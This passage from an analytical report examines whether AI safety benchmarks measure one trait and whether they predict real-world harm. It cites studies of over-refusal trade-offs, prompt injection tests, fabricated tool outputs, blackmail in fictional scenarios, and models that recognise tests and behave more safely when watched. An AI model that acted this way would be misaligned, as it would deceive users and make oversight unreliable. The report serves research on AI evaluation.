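Researchers often confuse the causes of a quality with its symptoms. *Satisfaction with quality of ICU care for patients and families* reports that its own statistical models, like those for similar questionnaires, treated the questions as measuring symptoms of satisfaction, when most were better understood as measuring its causes.

The distinction between reflective and formative measures affects how much the weights matter. Suppose two components have equal spreads, and one designer weights them equally while another weights them 75% and 25%. If the components have a correlation of 0.9, the two designers' totals have a correlation of 0.99, so the choice of weights matters little. The correlation between the totals falls to 0.89 if the components are uncorrelated, and to 0.64 if they have a correlation of −0.7. Dropping one symptom from a reflective measure also changes little,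 but dropping the biology component from a formative index changes what the index measures.

Designers of AI risk scores rely on both justifications, usually without saying so. Emmerson and colleagues average their scores for weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and manipulation. The result makes most sense as a formative index, because these are separate dangers that together make up systemic risk. But within the manipulation category, they average eleven tests and present the result as a measure of manipulation. This is closer to a reflective claim, which is plausible only if the eleven tests tend to agree.

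If a model ranks as safest on six tests, readers of a leaderboard may conclude that it is safe in general, even in situations nobody tested. This conclusion requires a general trait of safety behind all six scores. A formative index supports conclusions only about the dangers it includes.

### How researchers look for a common trait

Factor analysis starts from a table of correlations between tests and looks for a small number of latent factors that could have produced it. A test's loading on a factor is how strongly the factor affects that test. With a single factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 should have correlations of 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8), 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5) and 0.40 (0.8 × 0.5). If no set of loadings produces correlations close to the observed ones, the researcher adds a second factor, then more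 if needed.

Random data contain chance correlations that can look like factors. Horn's parallel analysis, a standard check, keeps a factor only if it explains more variation than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size.

Exams often measure one thing. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, describe a basic-skills exam with six subscores. The first factor accounted for 72% of the variation, and no other factor accounted for more than about 8%.

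Item response theory works with the answers to individual questions. It assumes that each test-taker has an ability *θ*, that each question has a difficulty *b* and a steepness *a*, and that the chance of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

In an AI safety test, a "correct" answer is a safe one. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers safely half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it answers safely 73% of the time when the question's steepness, *a*, is 1 and 95% of the time when *a* is 3, so steeper questions distinguish better between models. Because the method accounts for each question's difficulty, it can also put models that answered different questions on the same scale.

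### How many traits safety tests measure

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied both methods to eight safety benchmarks. They collected one reply per question from up to 192 models and kept 5,067 questions. They then estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results.

A single factor explained 47% of the variation in ability and fitted the correlations badly. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit that researchers usually want below about 0.08, was 0.32. Two factors explained 69% but scored 0.88 on another measure of fit, below the conventional minimum of 0.95. Three factors explained 77% and scored 0.97 on the same measure.

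| Factor | Benchmarks | What grades the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | A language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A specialised scoring model |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for set phrases |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusing harmful requests, and their correlation was 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Its correlations with the other two were between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) but a moderate one with contextual harm (0.65).

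Fonseca Rivera and colleagues object that an unweighted average of such tests counts the same behaviour repeatedly when several tests measure it. Five of the eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, so an unweighted average would give that behaviour 62.5% of the weight and truthfulness 12.5%. They also object that an average hides the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering innocent ones.

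The evidence against a single factor is strong, but it is uncertain whether there are two or three, because one version of parallel analysis kept three and another kept two. The factor names only summarize which tests grouped together. Grading may explain part of the pattern, since the table shows tests with the same kind of grader on the same factor. Do-Not-Answer tests refusal, so one would expect it to group with HarmBench rather than with TruthfulQA.

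Scoring the factors separately need not take many questions. Three tests of 25 questions each ranked new models on the three factors in nearly the same order as the full set did, with correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89.

These benchmarks mostly test what models say in reply to a prompt. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied tests for agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's past actions are unsafe. InjecAgent hides hostile instructions in material that an agent reads, and AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks with several steps. Eighteen models had usable results on all three, and these five show how much the scores can differ (higher is safer, and the R-Judge figure is the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless):

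| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm, the worst on R-Judge and second to last on InjecAgent. Across all the models with results, the rank correlation was 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The reported median correlation of 0.22 appears to cover five tests, including two of knowledge rather than safety.

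Parallel analysis of those five tests kept no factors, but Wang and colleagues say that 18 models are too few to support any claim about latent factors. The result also seems to depend on the method. The first factor accounted for 40.8% of the variation when calculated from ranks, just below the level that random data could reach, and 48.7% when calculated from the scores themselves, which would have been enough to keep it.

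Correlations from small samples can be misleading. In an earlier stage of the same study, with seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognising danger and refusing to cause it. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Among random groups of seven drawn from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

### Tests with the same label

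Tests of different behaviour can reasonably disagree, but disagreement between tests that are supposed to measure the same thing is more worrying. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and labelled each benchmark by what its creators say it measures. They used four labels for capability, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven for safety, such as refusal, bias and privacy. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

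Benchmarks with the same capability label produced fairly consistent model rankings, but those with the same safety label often didn't. For refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many pairs of benchmarks had near-zero or negative correlations.

The researchers also tested this on individual answers. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, one ability score per model should predict the answers to both about as well as two separate scores do. Using separate scores raised the AUROC by only 0.012 for pairs with the same capability label, but by 0.032 for pairs with the same safety label. The gain was largest, at 0.062, for pairs in which one benchmark tested refusal and the other over-refusal, which fits the trade-off that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found.

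Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with each other, which makes the agreement among capability tests less impressive. All of them may mostly measure general ability. But the findings held for models released both before and after October 2024, so the contrast with safety tests does not depend on one generation of models.

Agreement between two benchmarks can depend more on how answers are graded than on what the benchmarks test. Desai and colleagues analysed tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal to see what predicted a high correlation between two benchmarks. Sharing a format, such as multiple choice or free text graded by a language model, predicted this more strongly than sharing a subject label (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they classified formats only by whether a language model did the grading, sharing a label no longer predicted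 higher agreement. This makes it more plausible that graders explain part of the three-factor result.

Some benchmarks seem to be mislabeled. BBQ tests for social bias with questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, so a developer could raise it without making a model less prejudiced.

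### Overlap with general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far safety benchmarks measured general capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and found the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. It captured 70.8% of the variation, so they used it as a capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between this capability score and each safety benchmark, with every safety benchmark scored so that higher meant safer.

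| What the benchmark rewards | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising ethical problems | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Replies that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
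| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety.

The choice of formula alone can decide whether a safety test tracks a model's accuracy. The Brier score, a measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the actual outcome. It can be split into a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. In a comparison of models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while the calibration error alone correlated with it at 0.20.

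The table also shows why adding test scores together can mislead. As models become more capable, their scores on ETHICS tend to rise and their scores on WMDP tend to fall. An average of the two could stay flat while models became better at recognising ethical problems and more useful to someone making a weapon.

A strong correlation with capability means something different for a risk score than for a measure of research progress. Ren and colleagues wanted to identify benchmarks that could show whether safety research had achieved anything beyond making models more capable. A risk score is meant to measure danger, so if more capable models know more about weapons, its weapons component should correlate with capability.

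In 2026, Wang and colleagues combined two knowledge tests into a capability score and found that R-Judge's relation to capability depended on how they scored it. A measure that gave equal weight to dangerous and harmless records had a correlation of 0.71 with one of the knowledge tests, compared with 0.16 for a measure that used only the harmless records. They also tested whether models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. The correlation was −0.16 after the researchers added 19 more models, but the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

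A capability score also leaves much of the variation in safety unexplained. Among the more capable models in the expanded sample, scores for avoiding blackmail and leaks ranged from 0.01 to 1.00. Desai and colleagues found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other. Some of the correlations with capability were negative, so a more capable model would not necessarily score higher on these tests.

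The truthfulness factor that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found may also partly reflect capability, since TruthfulQA scores tracked capability closely in 2024. They used a free-text version of the test and included no capability benchmarks, so their analysis can't show whether it does.

### Poor tests or separate risks

A defender of a combined score could argue that low correlations come from bad measurement and that better tests would reveal a common trait. Random error does weaken correlations. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the variation in a test's scores that is not error. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.5 and their observed correlation is 0.22, the corrected correlation is 0.44.

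Correcting for unreliability barely changes the agent tests' correlations. Wang and colleagues repeatedly split each benchmark's questions in half and compared the results, and the three main tests had reliabilities of 0.96 to 0.99. However, they ran each model only once on each test, so this check covers the choice of questions but not how much a model's behaviour would vary between runs.

A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing, and the agent tests have several such faults. R-Judge's main published score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are right. If a share *π* of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2*π*/(1 + *π*). In R-Judge *π* is 0.527, so this program scores 0.690, which is better than five of the 21 models with usable results. AgentHarm counts a failed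 attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. This may partly explain why Llama 3.1 8B came first.

On InjecAgent, Llama 3.1 8B gave valid replies to only 116 of 300 items, and its score of 0.32 covers only those. The score would be 0.12 if every invalid reply counted as a successful attack and 0.74 if every one counted as safe. Better tests might therefore agree more than current ones do.

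But some of the disagreement probably reflects separate risks. Desai and colleagues point out that safety depends on the task, the user, the setting and the standard applied, so weak correlations may reflect the nature of the concept. They give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. Its total is useful even though the five signs it adds up need not correlate.

Wang and colleagues' results also support this view, because tests of similar behaviour agreed. AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, and their scores had a correlation of 0.72 after the researchers adjusted for capability (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). R-Judge and InjecAgent showed no clear relation to the jailbreak test.

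The meaning of a low correlation between two tests depends on what they are supposed to measure. If both are supposed to measure refusal but they rank models differently, at least one is faulty or "refusal" covers more than one thing, and in either case their average is hard to interpret. If one test measures cyber offence and the other measures deception, a low correlation is not evidence against either test.

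High correlations between safety measures don't prove that they measure a common trait. Anthropic's lead in all four categories of the Systemic Risk Index could reflect a general difference in safety, but it could also reflect how readily its models refuse.

The existing evidence doesn't support treating a sum of AI safety tests as a measure of one general trait. A sum can still be a formative index of several dangers, but its designer then has to justify the weights by arguing for how much each danger should count, rather than by citing agreement between the tests.

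### When a component deserves its own score

Even if there are several factors, some component scores may be too noisy to be worth publishing. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, Haberman (2005) proposed a rule for exams that a subscore should be reported only if it predicts the student's true subscore better than the total score does. The true subscore is the average the student would get over endless equivalent versions of that part of the test. The observed subscore is a very noisy measure of it because it uses few questions. The total is less noisy because it uses more questions, but it also measures other things.

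Sinharay and colleagues explain the calculation. The share of the variance in the true subscore that the observed subscore predicts is simply the subscore's reliability. The share that the total predicts is the square of the correlation between the true subscore and the observed total. Error in the total weakens that correlation by the square root of the total's reliability, so the square works out as

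Share predicted by the total = (correlation between true subscore and true total)² × reliability of the total

Suppose the subscore has a reliability of 0.70 and the total a reliability of 0.90. If their true correlation is 0.95, the total predicts 0.95² × 0.90 = 0.81 of the variance in what the subscore is meant to measure. This is more than the subscore's own 0.70, so the total is the better predictor. If the true correlation is 0.50, the total predicts only 0.23, and the subscore is worth reporting. The two predict equally well at a correlation of 0.88.

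An exam for future primary-school teachers in the United States shows how often subscores fail this test. It has four subjects with 30 questions each:

| Subject | Share predicted by the subscore | Share predicted by the total |
|---|---|---|
| Language and reading | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Only the mathematics subscore deserves reporting. The module's invented candidate, Mary, has a roughly average total but gets only 12 out of 30 in mathematics. Her true mathematics score is estimated at 18.3 from her total but 13.1 from her subscore. Someone who saw only the total would not know that she needed help in mathematics. The module cites a survey of 25 exams in which 16 had no subscore that passed the test, although several of those 16 reported subscores anyway.

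Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer a shortcut for deciding whether a subscore is worth reporting. It is worth reporting if 1.15 + 0.51*r*₁ − 0.67*r*₂ is above 1, where *r*₁ is the subscore's reliability and *r*₂ is its correlation with the rest of the test, corrected for error. The shortcut and Haberman's method led to the same decision for all 12 subscores on two medical and public-health exams. But Wedman and Lyrén (2015), in *Methods for Examining the Psychometric Quality of Subscores*, note that Haberman and others think the shortcut is often inaccurate, while its inventors say it works if the inputs are precise enough. Wedman and Lyrén recommend Haberman's method, which needs little more data.

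The published figures for the agent tests are enough for a rough version of the calculation. It assumes that someone rescales R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm to the same spread and adds them up:

| Test | Share predicted by its own score | Share predicted by the total |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| InjecAgent | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| AgentHarm | 0.96 | 0.15 |

All three pass by a wide margin. The total predicts AgentHarm scores especially poorly, because scores on the other two tests are either almost uncorrelated with them or negatively correlated. The values in the first column would be lower if they included variation between runs, and the correlations behind the second column come from slightly different groups of models. Neither problem is likely to close gaps this large.

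HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, by contrast, have a correlation of 0.89. If they are equally reliable, each would need a reliability above about 0.94 to estimate its own true score better than their combined score does. A scorecard could reasonably merge them into one component for refusing harmful requests.

Haberman's test has limits as a guide for AI. Its result depends on which models are in the sample, so a subscore that adds little across 200 varied models might add a lot among the ten most capable. It also measures a subscore's average usefulness, and a total that predicts biological risk well for most systems can still miss the one system that is dangerous only in biology. Finally, it can't detect whether a benchmark measures the wrong thing. A benchmark that measured only the length of a model's answers could pass easily, because it could be highly reliable and unrelated to the total.

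## Which components of AI risk predict harm?

A benchmark can be reliable and distinct from every other benchmark yet fail to predict harm. Testing whether it predicts harm requires comparing its scores with what the systems later did. With enough comparisons, researchers could estimate how strongly each component predicts harm, as Pölkki and colleagues did for failing organs. Very few of these comparisons exist for AI, and they cover everyday misbehaviour by chatbots rather than disasters.

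### What it takes to fit weights

To estimate predictive weights, researchers need risk scores for many systems, set before the outcomes happened, along with a recorded outcome and a measure of exposure (how much people used the system, and for what) for each one. Intensive care researchers have equivalent data on patients.

| Requirement | Intensive care | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Many cases | 3.34 million admissions in Ranzani and colleagues' data | A few dozen leading models |
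| An outcome for each | The patient survives or dies | Incidents that somebody noticed and reported |
| Exposure | One stay per record | Usage figures are mostly private |
| Scores fixed beforehand | First-day scores come before the outcome | Models, safeguards and tests often change after release |

A count of incidents means little without a count of uses, because a model has millions of conversations, whereas a patient dies or survives only once. Suppose one model causes 10 incidents in 10 billion conversations and another causes 2 in 100 million. The first has five times as many incidents, but the second's incident rate is 20 times as high.

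Harm also depends on how common each kind of request is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a 1% failure rate on a rare kind of request has a very different effect from the same rate on a common one. If one conversation in 100 touches on hate speech and one in 10,000 on extremism, a model that fails at the same rate on both will produce a hundred times as many hateful replies as extremist ones.

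The small number of models is an even bigger obstacle. If 40 models were scored on ten components unrelated to harm, and three of the models later had a serious incident, each component would have about a 5% chance of reaching an AUROC of 0.8 by luck. If the components were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is about 38%. A researcher who fitted weights to these data could easily give most of the weight to a useless component.

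A common rule of thumb for logistic regression is to have at least ten bad outcomes per weight. Estimating weights for ten components would therefore require about 100 systems with serious incidents, plus others without. Ranzani and colleagues had about 270,000 deaths for six organs. Even 40 models would provide less information than 40 independent cases, because models from one company share training methods, safeguards and users.

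Wang and colleagues had this problem when they compared agent safety tests with success at ordinary tasks. With 19 models, they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was at least about 0.62, and most useful predictors are weaker than that.

### Records of harm

The best-known public record is the AI Incident Database. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts 362 incidents in the database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Human editors check each submission, which makes the records more accurate but slower to appear. Coverage also leans towards English-language media and incidents that got a lot of attention.

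The OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news in several languages. It recorded an average of 326 incidents a month in the six months to January 2026, about eleven times the rate in the AI Incident Database. The amount of recorded harm therefore depends heavily on who collects the reports and how.

The trend is hard to interpret too. The AI Incident Database grew by 55% in a year, but in a survey of businesses by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share reporting any AI incident stayed at 8%. Among businesses that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. More reported incidents could reflect more dangerous systems, more use or more interest from journalists.

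Many incidents can't be evidence for or against any model's score because nobody knows which model was involved. Stanford HAI's examples from 2025 include websites that imitated a bankrupt shop and romance scams that used faked videos of an actor, but Stanford HAI names no model in either case.

In another of its examples, an update relaxed a chatbot's filters and the chatbot started producing hateful replies, which users shared widely. A database could list this as one incident or several. For fitting weights, it is much closer to one, because all the replies had the same cause. If 20 of 50 recorded incidents came from a single faulty update, the data would contain only 31 independent events.

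Developers' own disclosures contain details that outsiders can't get, but companies differ in how hard they look for failures and how much they publish. A company that investigates thoroughly may have a worse public record than one that doesn't. OpenAI says that incidents involving a new model built for long tasks led it to pause internal use of the model. It then turned the failures into tests, and reports that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring and other safeguards in the same period, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from changes in the behaviour the tests measured.

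Public safety scores are also scarce. Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven leading models had reported results on nine safety and responsibility benchmarks. Only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, had results for more than two. Developers run other tests internally, but outsiders can't match unpublished scores to incidents.

Monitoring real conversations solves the problem of exposure, because whoever samples the conversations knows how many there are. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four of OpenAI's models. A language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. In 322 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 presented something as true that its own reasoning indicated was false. It produced extremist content in about 5 of every 100,000.

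The sample behind these figures leaves out business accounts, OpenAI's coding tool, access through other companies' software, and conversations with attached files. Only the developer can do this kind of monitoring. The graders count bad replies rather than harm, so a reply that nobody acted on counts the same as one that led to an injury.

A model's rate of misbehaviour can vary over time, even when it is measured on a large sample. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than they changed when a new model replaced it. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this weekly variation.

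### Test results and later behaviour

Williams and colleagues also tested whether a method they call deployment simulation could predict these rates before a model's release. They took real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They graded these replies, then used the same graders on the new model's real conversations after its release.

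They compared it with OpenAI's standard safety tests, which consist of real prompts that had drawn bad replies from earlier models. Those tests cover nine kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and sexual content, so with three changes of model there were 27 changes to predict:

| Changes in the real rate | Number | Direction right, simulation | Direction right, standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
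| By a factor of at least 1.5 | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

Simulation was clearly better than the standard tests on large changes, but neither method did much better than chance on small ones. Three of the standard tests' six misses on large changes were for extremism, where the test recorded 0.0% unsafe replies for every model and so couldn't show whether the real rate was rising or falling. Any component score at the bottom of its scale has the same problem.

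Simulation correctly predicted a large rise in the share of replies in which a model misstated or invented the output of a tool. The rate was 65 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted 198 for GPT-5.4, close to the actual 207. Other predictions were far off. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched in 1.7 replies per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated set-up and the real one, and suspect the main cause was generating the replies through a different software pipeline from the one that serves real users.

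Across 60 predictions for three models, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how good the predictions were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the predictions correlate with the real rates at 0.88, but the previous model's real rates correlate with them almost as well, at 0.87. In the researchers' own test on GPT-5.4, simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories than assuming no change from the previous model, but its average error, on the measure they had chosen in advance, was no lower.

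Simulation is useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one. It predicted the new rate more closely than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and fixed the GPT-5.4 predictions before they looked at the outcomes, which is rare in this field. They later corrected errors in the comparison figures, so they say the final result favouring simulation over the standard tests (p = 0.047) doesn't count as confirmation.

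Outside testers don't have OpenAI's conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models each write new replies in about 100,000 of these chats. The resulting rates correlated with the real ones at 0.65.

For a scorecard, it matters more whether the method ranks models correctly within one kind of misbehaviour. The average rank correlation within each kind was 0.57, which is encouraging but imprecise because it is based on only five models.

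The public chats worked much worse for misbehaviour connected with agents, such as claiming to have finished a task or to be working in the background, with errors about 37 times as large as for other categories. This gap is serious because agents can take harmful actions themselves.

Sheahan and Carroll also used the public chats to rank models from four companies, then compared the results with those from Petri, an Anthropic audit tool that uses invented scenarios to look for dangerous behaviour such as deception and resistance to oversight. The two methods put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order. The researchers suggest this may be because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary failures, such as invented facts and poor judgement about when to refuse. If so, the methods agree because both measure everyday quality, and neither ordinary chats nor Petri's overall score is good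 evidence about rare, severe failures.

### Models that recognise tests

A test can also fail to predict behaviour because the model recognises it as a test. Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 the full record of each conversation and asked whether it came from a test or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of records from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It often identified tests by their exam-style questions or requests for files with typical test names.

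A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while taking one, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about how people were checking on it. They found such signs in 62% to 76% of samples from tests of scheming and cheating, but in only 0.12% of real conversations. The model openly stated that it was in a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of the test samples and 0.018% of real conversations. In the simulated deployments, the rates of both were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

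A model that can recognise tests may score as safer than a model that does less harm in real use. Suppose model P acts harmfully in 10% of the situations it classifies as real and 1% of those it classifies as tests, while model Q acts harmfully in 5% of both. If P recognises 90% of the tests, its measured rate is 1.9%, so it looks safer than Q. In real use, which P rarely classifies as a test, it acts harmfully about twice as often as Q. Averaging in more tests doesn't correct the ranking if P recognises those too.

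This kind of error probably affects some components more than others. A model that detects signs of a test is unlikely to change its answer to a chemistry question, unless it is hiding its ability. But if it has learned that people look for deception in tests, its deception score may be the least reliable score in its risk profile. More capable models may also be better at recognising tests, and if so, the error would grow as models become more dangerous.

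### Which components have support

The table summarises the evidence that a component predicts something outside its own test. Only the first two rows involve real use.

| Component | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday deception and disallowed content, in simulated deployment | Rates in ChatGPT | Direction right for 84% of large changes |
| Refusal of difficult prompts | Rates in ChatGPT | Direction right for 7 of 13 large changes |
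| Agent safety (R-Judge, InjecAgent, AgentHarm) | Blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | Correlations of 0.13 to 0.37, all compatible with chance |
| General knowledge | Success in simulated retail tasks | Correlation of 0.60 |
| Cyber offence, biological knowledge, sabotage | No real outcomes | Unknown |

Propensity tests have the best support as predictors of harm, provided that the test resembles ordinary use and the behaviour happens often enough to be counted. The evidence all comes from one company's study of its own models, so nobody knows whether the results would help a buyer choose between two companies.

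The evidence on safeguards is weaker. A refusal test can help estimate how often ordinary users will get a bad reply, but it is less informative about determined attackers. Several leading models rated well on ordinary prompts in AILuminate, a safety benchmark that Stanford HAI describes, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to get round its defences. Average rates of bad replies in real traffic also don't show how well a safeguard would hold against the few people trying hardest to break it.

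There seems to be no direct evidence that capability tests predict harm. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.60 between knowledge and useful work, not harm. Bengio and colleagues report that some error-prone models scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones. There is a causal argument for testing capabilities, since knowing how to make a pathogen is plainly relevant to biological risk, but nobody has measured how much an extra ten points on a virology test raises the chance of an attack.

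The most severe components of risk are the hardest to check because they are rare. A system that causes harm on 1% of prompts would get through 520 prompts without a failure only about 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence that the true rate is lower. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that, for a 1% failure rate, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm. But a system that fails once in a million prompts would pass the same test more than 99.9% of the time. Simulated deployment has the same problem. A sample of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million.

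### What happened with software vulnerabilities

Computer security has already faced a similar question. Organisations can't fix every flaw in their software at once, so they use scores to decide which to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates each flaw's severity from 0 to 10, using a formula whose weights experts chose. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days, using a statistical model fitted to records of which flaws attackers have used.

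In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) compared the two scoring systems. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication and selected the top 5% of flaws under each system. They then checked which flaws the US government added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities over the next 180 days.

| Flaws published | Number of flaws | Places on each list | Later in the catalogue | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS |
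|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 38,368 | 1,919 | 40 | 16 | 5 |
| January to March 2026 | 15,141 | 758 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

A random 5% would have included about two of the 40, so in 2025 CVSS did somewhat better than chance and EPSS did much better. The CVSS result depends heavily on how the researchers broke ties, because flaws tied at 9.8 filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places. The researchers ranked tied flaws by publication date, earliest first. Under any tie-breaking rule, CVSS would have selected at most 9 of the 40.

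The early 2026 data include more than 15,000 scored cases and a well-defined outcome, but 11 events are too few to show which score was better. Depending on how ties are broken, CVSS could have caught anywhere from 1 to 5 of them. AI researchers who compare a few dozen models after a handful of incidents will have far weaker evidence.

Martinuz and Ceravolo tested version 4 of EPSS. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports results for version 5, released in June 2026. On a measure where guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1, version 5 scores 0.633 and version 4 scores 0.514 on the same data. These scores aren't AUROCs, and they come from a company whose team helped create EPSS. The company also says that fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would mean fixing over half of all published flaws. By its count, attackers went on to use only one in ten of the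 flaws with a CVSS score of 10, and that tenth made up 8% of all the flaws they used.

CVSS was meant to describe how severe a flaw is, not to predict attacks, and a flaw can be severe even if no attacker has noticed it. EPSS estimates how likely an attack is, but not how much damage it would do. A hospital deciding which flaws to fix first needs both, just as an AI risk assessment needs both likelihood and severity. Fitting weights to incidents would help only with likelihood.

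EPSS also uses much more information than CVSS, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the difference between expert weights and fitted ones. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists inputs such as the age of the flaw, online mentions, and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. As with APACHE in the cardiac unit, the extra information may matter more than the weights. EPSS's inputs also include the separate CVSS components, so these can still help to predict attacks even though the CVSS total predicts them poorly. This is a good reason to publish components alongside any total.

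A steady supply of outcomes made EPSS possible. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* mentions evidence that around 12,000 vulnerabilities are exploited every month. By contrast, the AI Incident Database gained 362 incidents in a year, across all kinds of AI systems and harms. The nearest AI equivalent to EPSS would probably be a model that predicts everyday misbehaviour, since that happens often enough to be counted.

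### When equal weights are good enough

A designer without outcome data may still be able to build a useful score by weighting the components equally. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes argued that equal weights often predict about as well as weights fitted to data, and sometimes better. In problems such as forecasting how well graduate students would do, experts were good at choosing what to measure and knowing which direction was favourable, but poor at combining the measurements in their heads. Putting the measurements on a common scale and adding them up predicted outcomes better than the experts' overall judgements.

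Equal weights can predict harm almost as well as the best possible weights. Suppose two uncorrelated components have equal spreads, and their correlations with harm are 0.4 and 0.2. The best weights count the first component twice as much as the second and give a total that has a correlation of 0.45 with harm, compared with 0.42 for equal weights.

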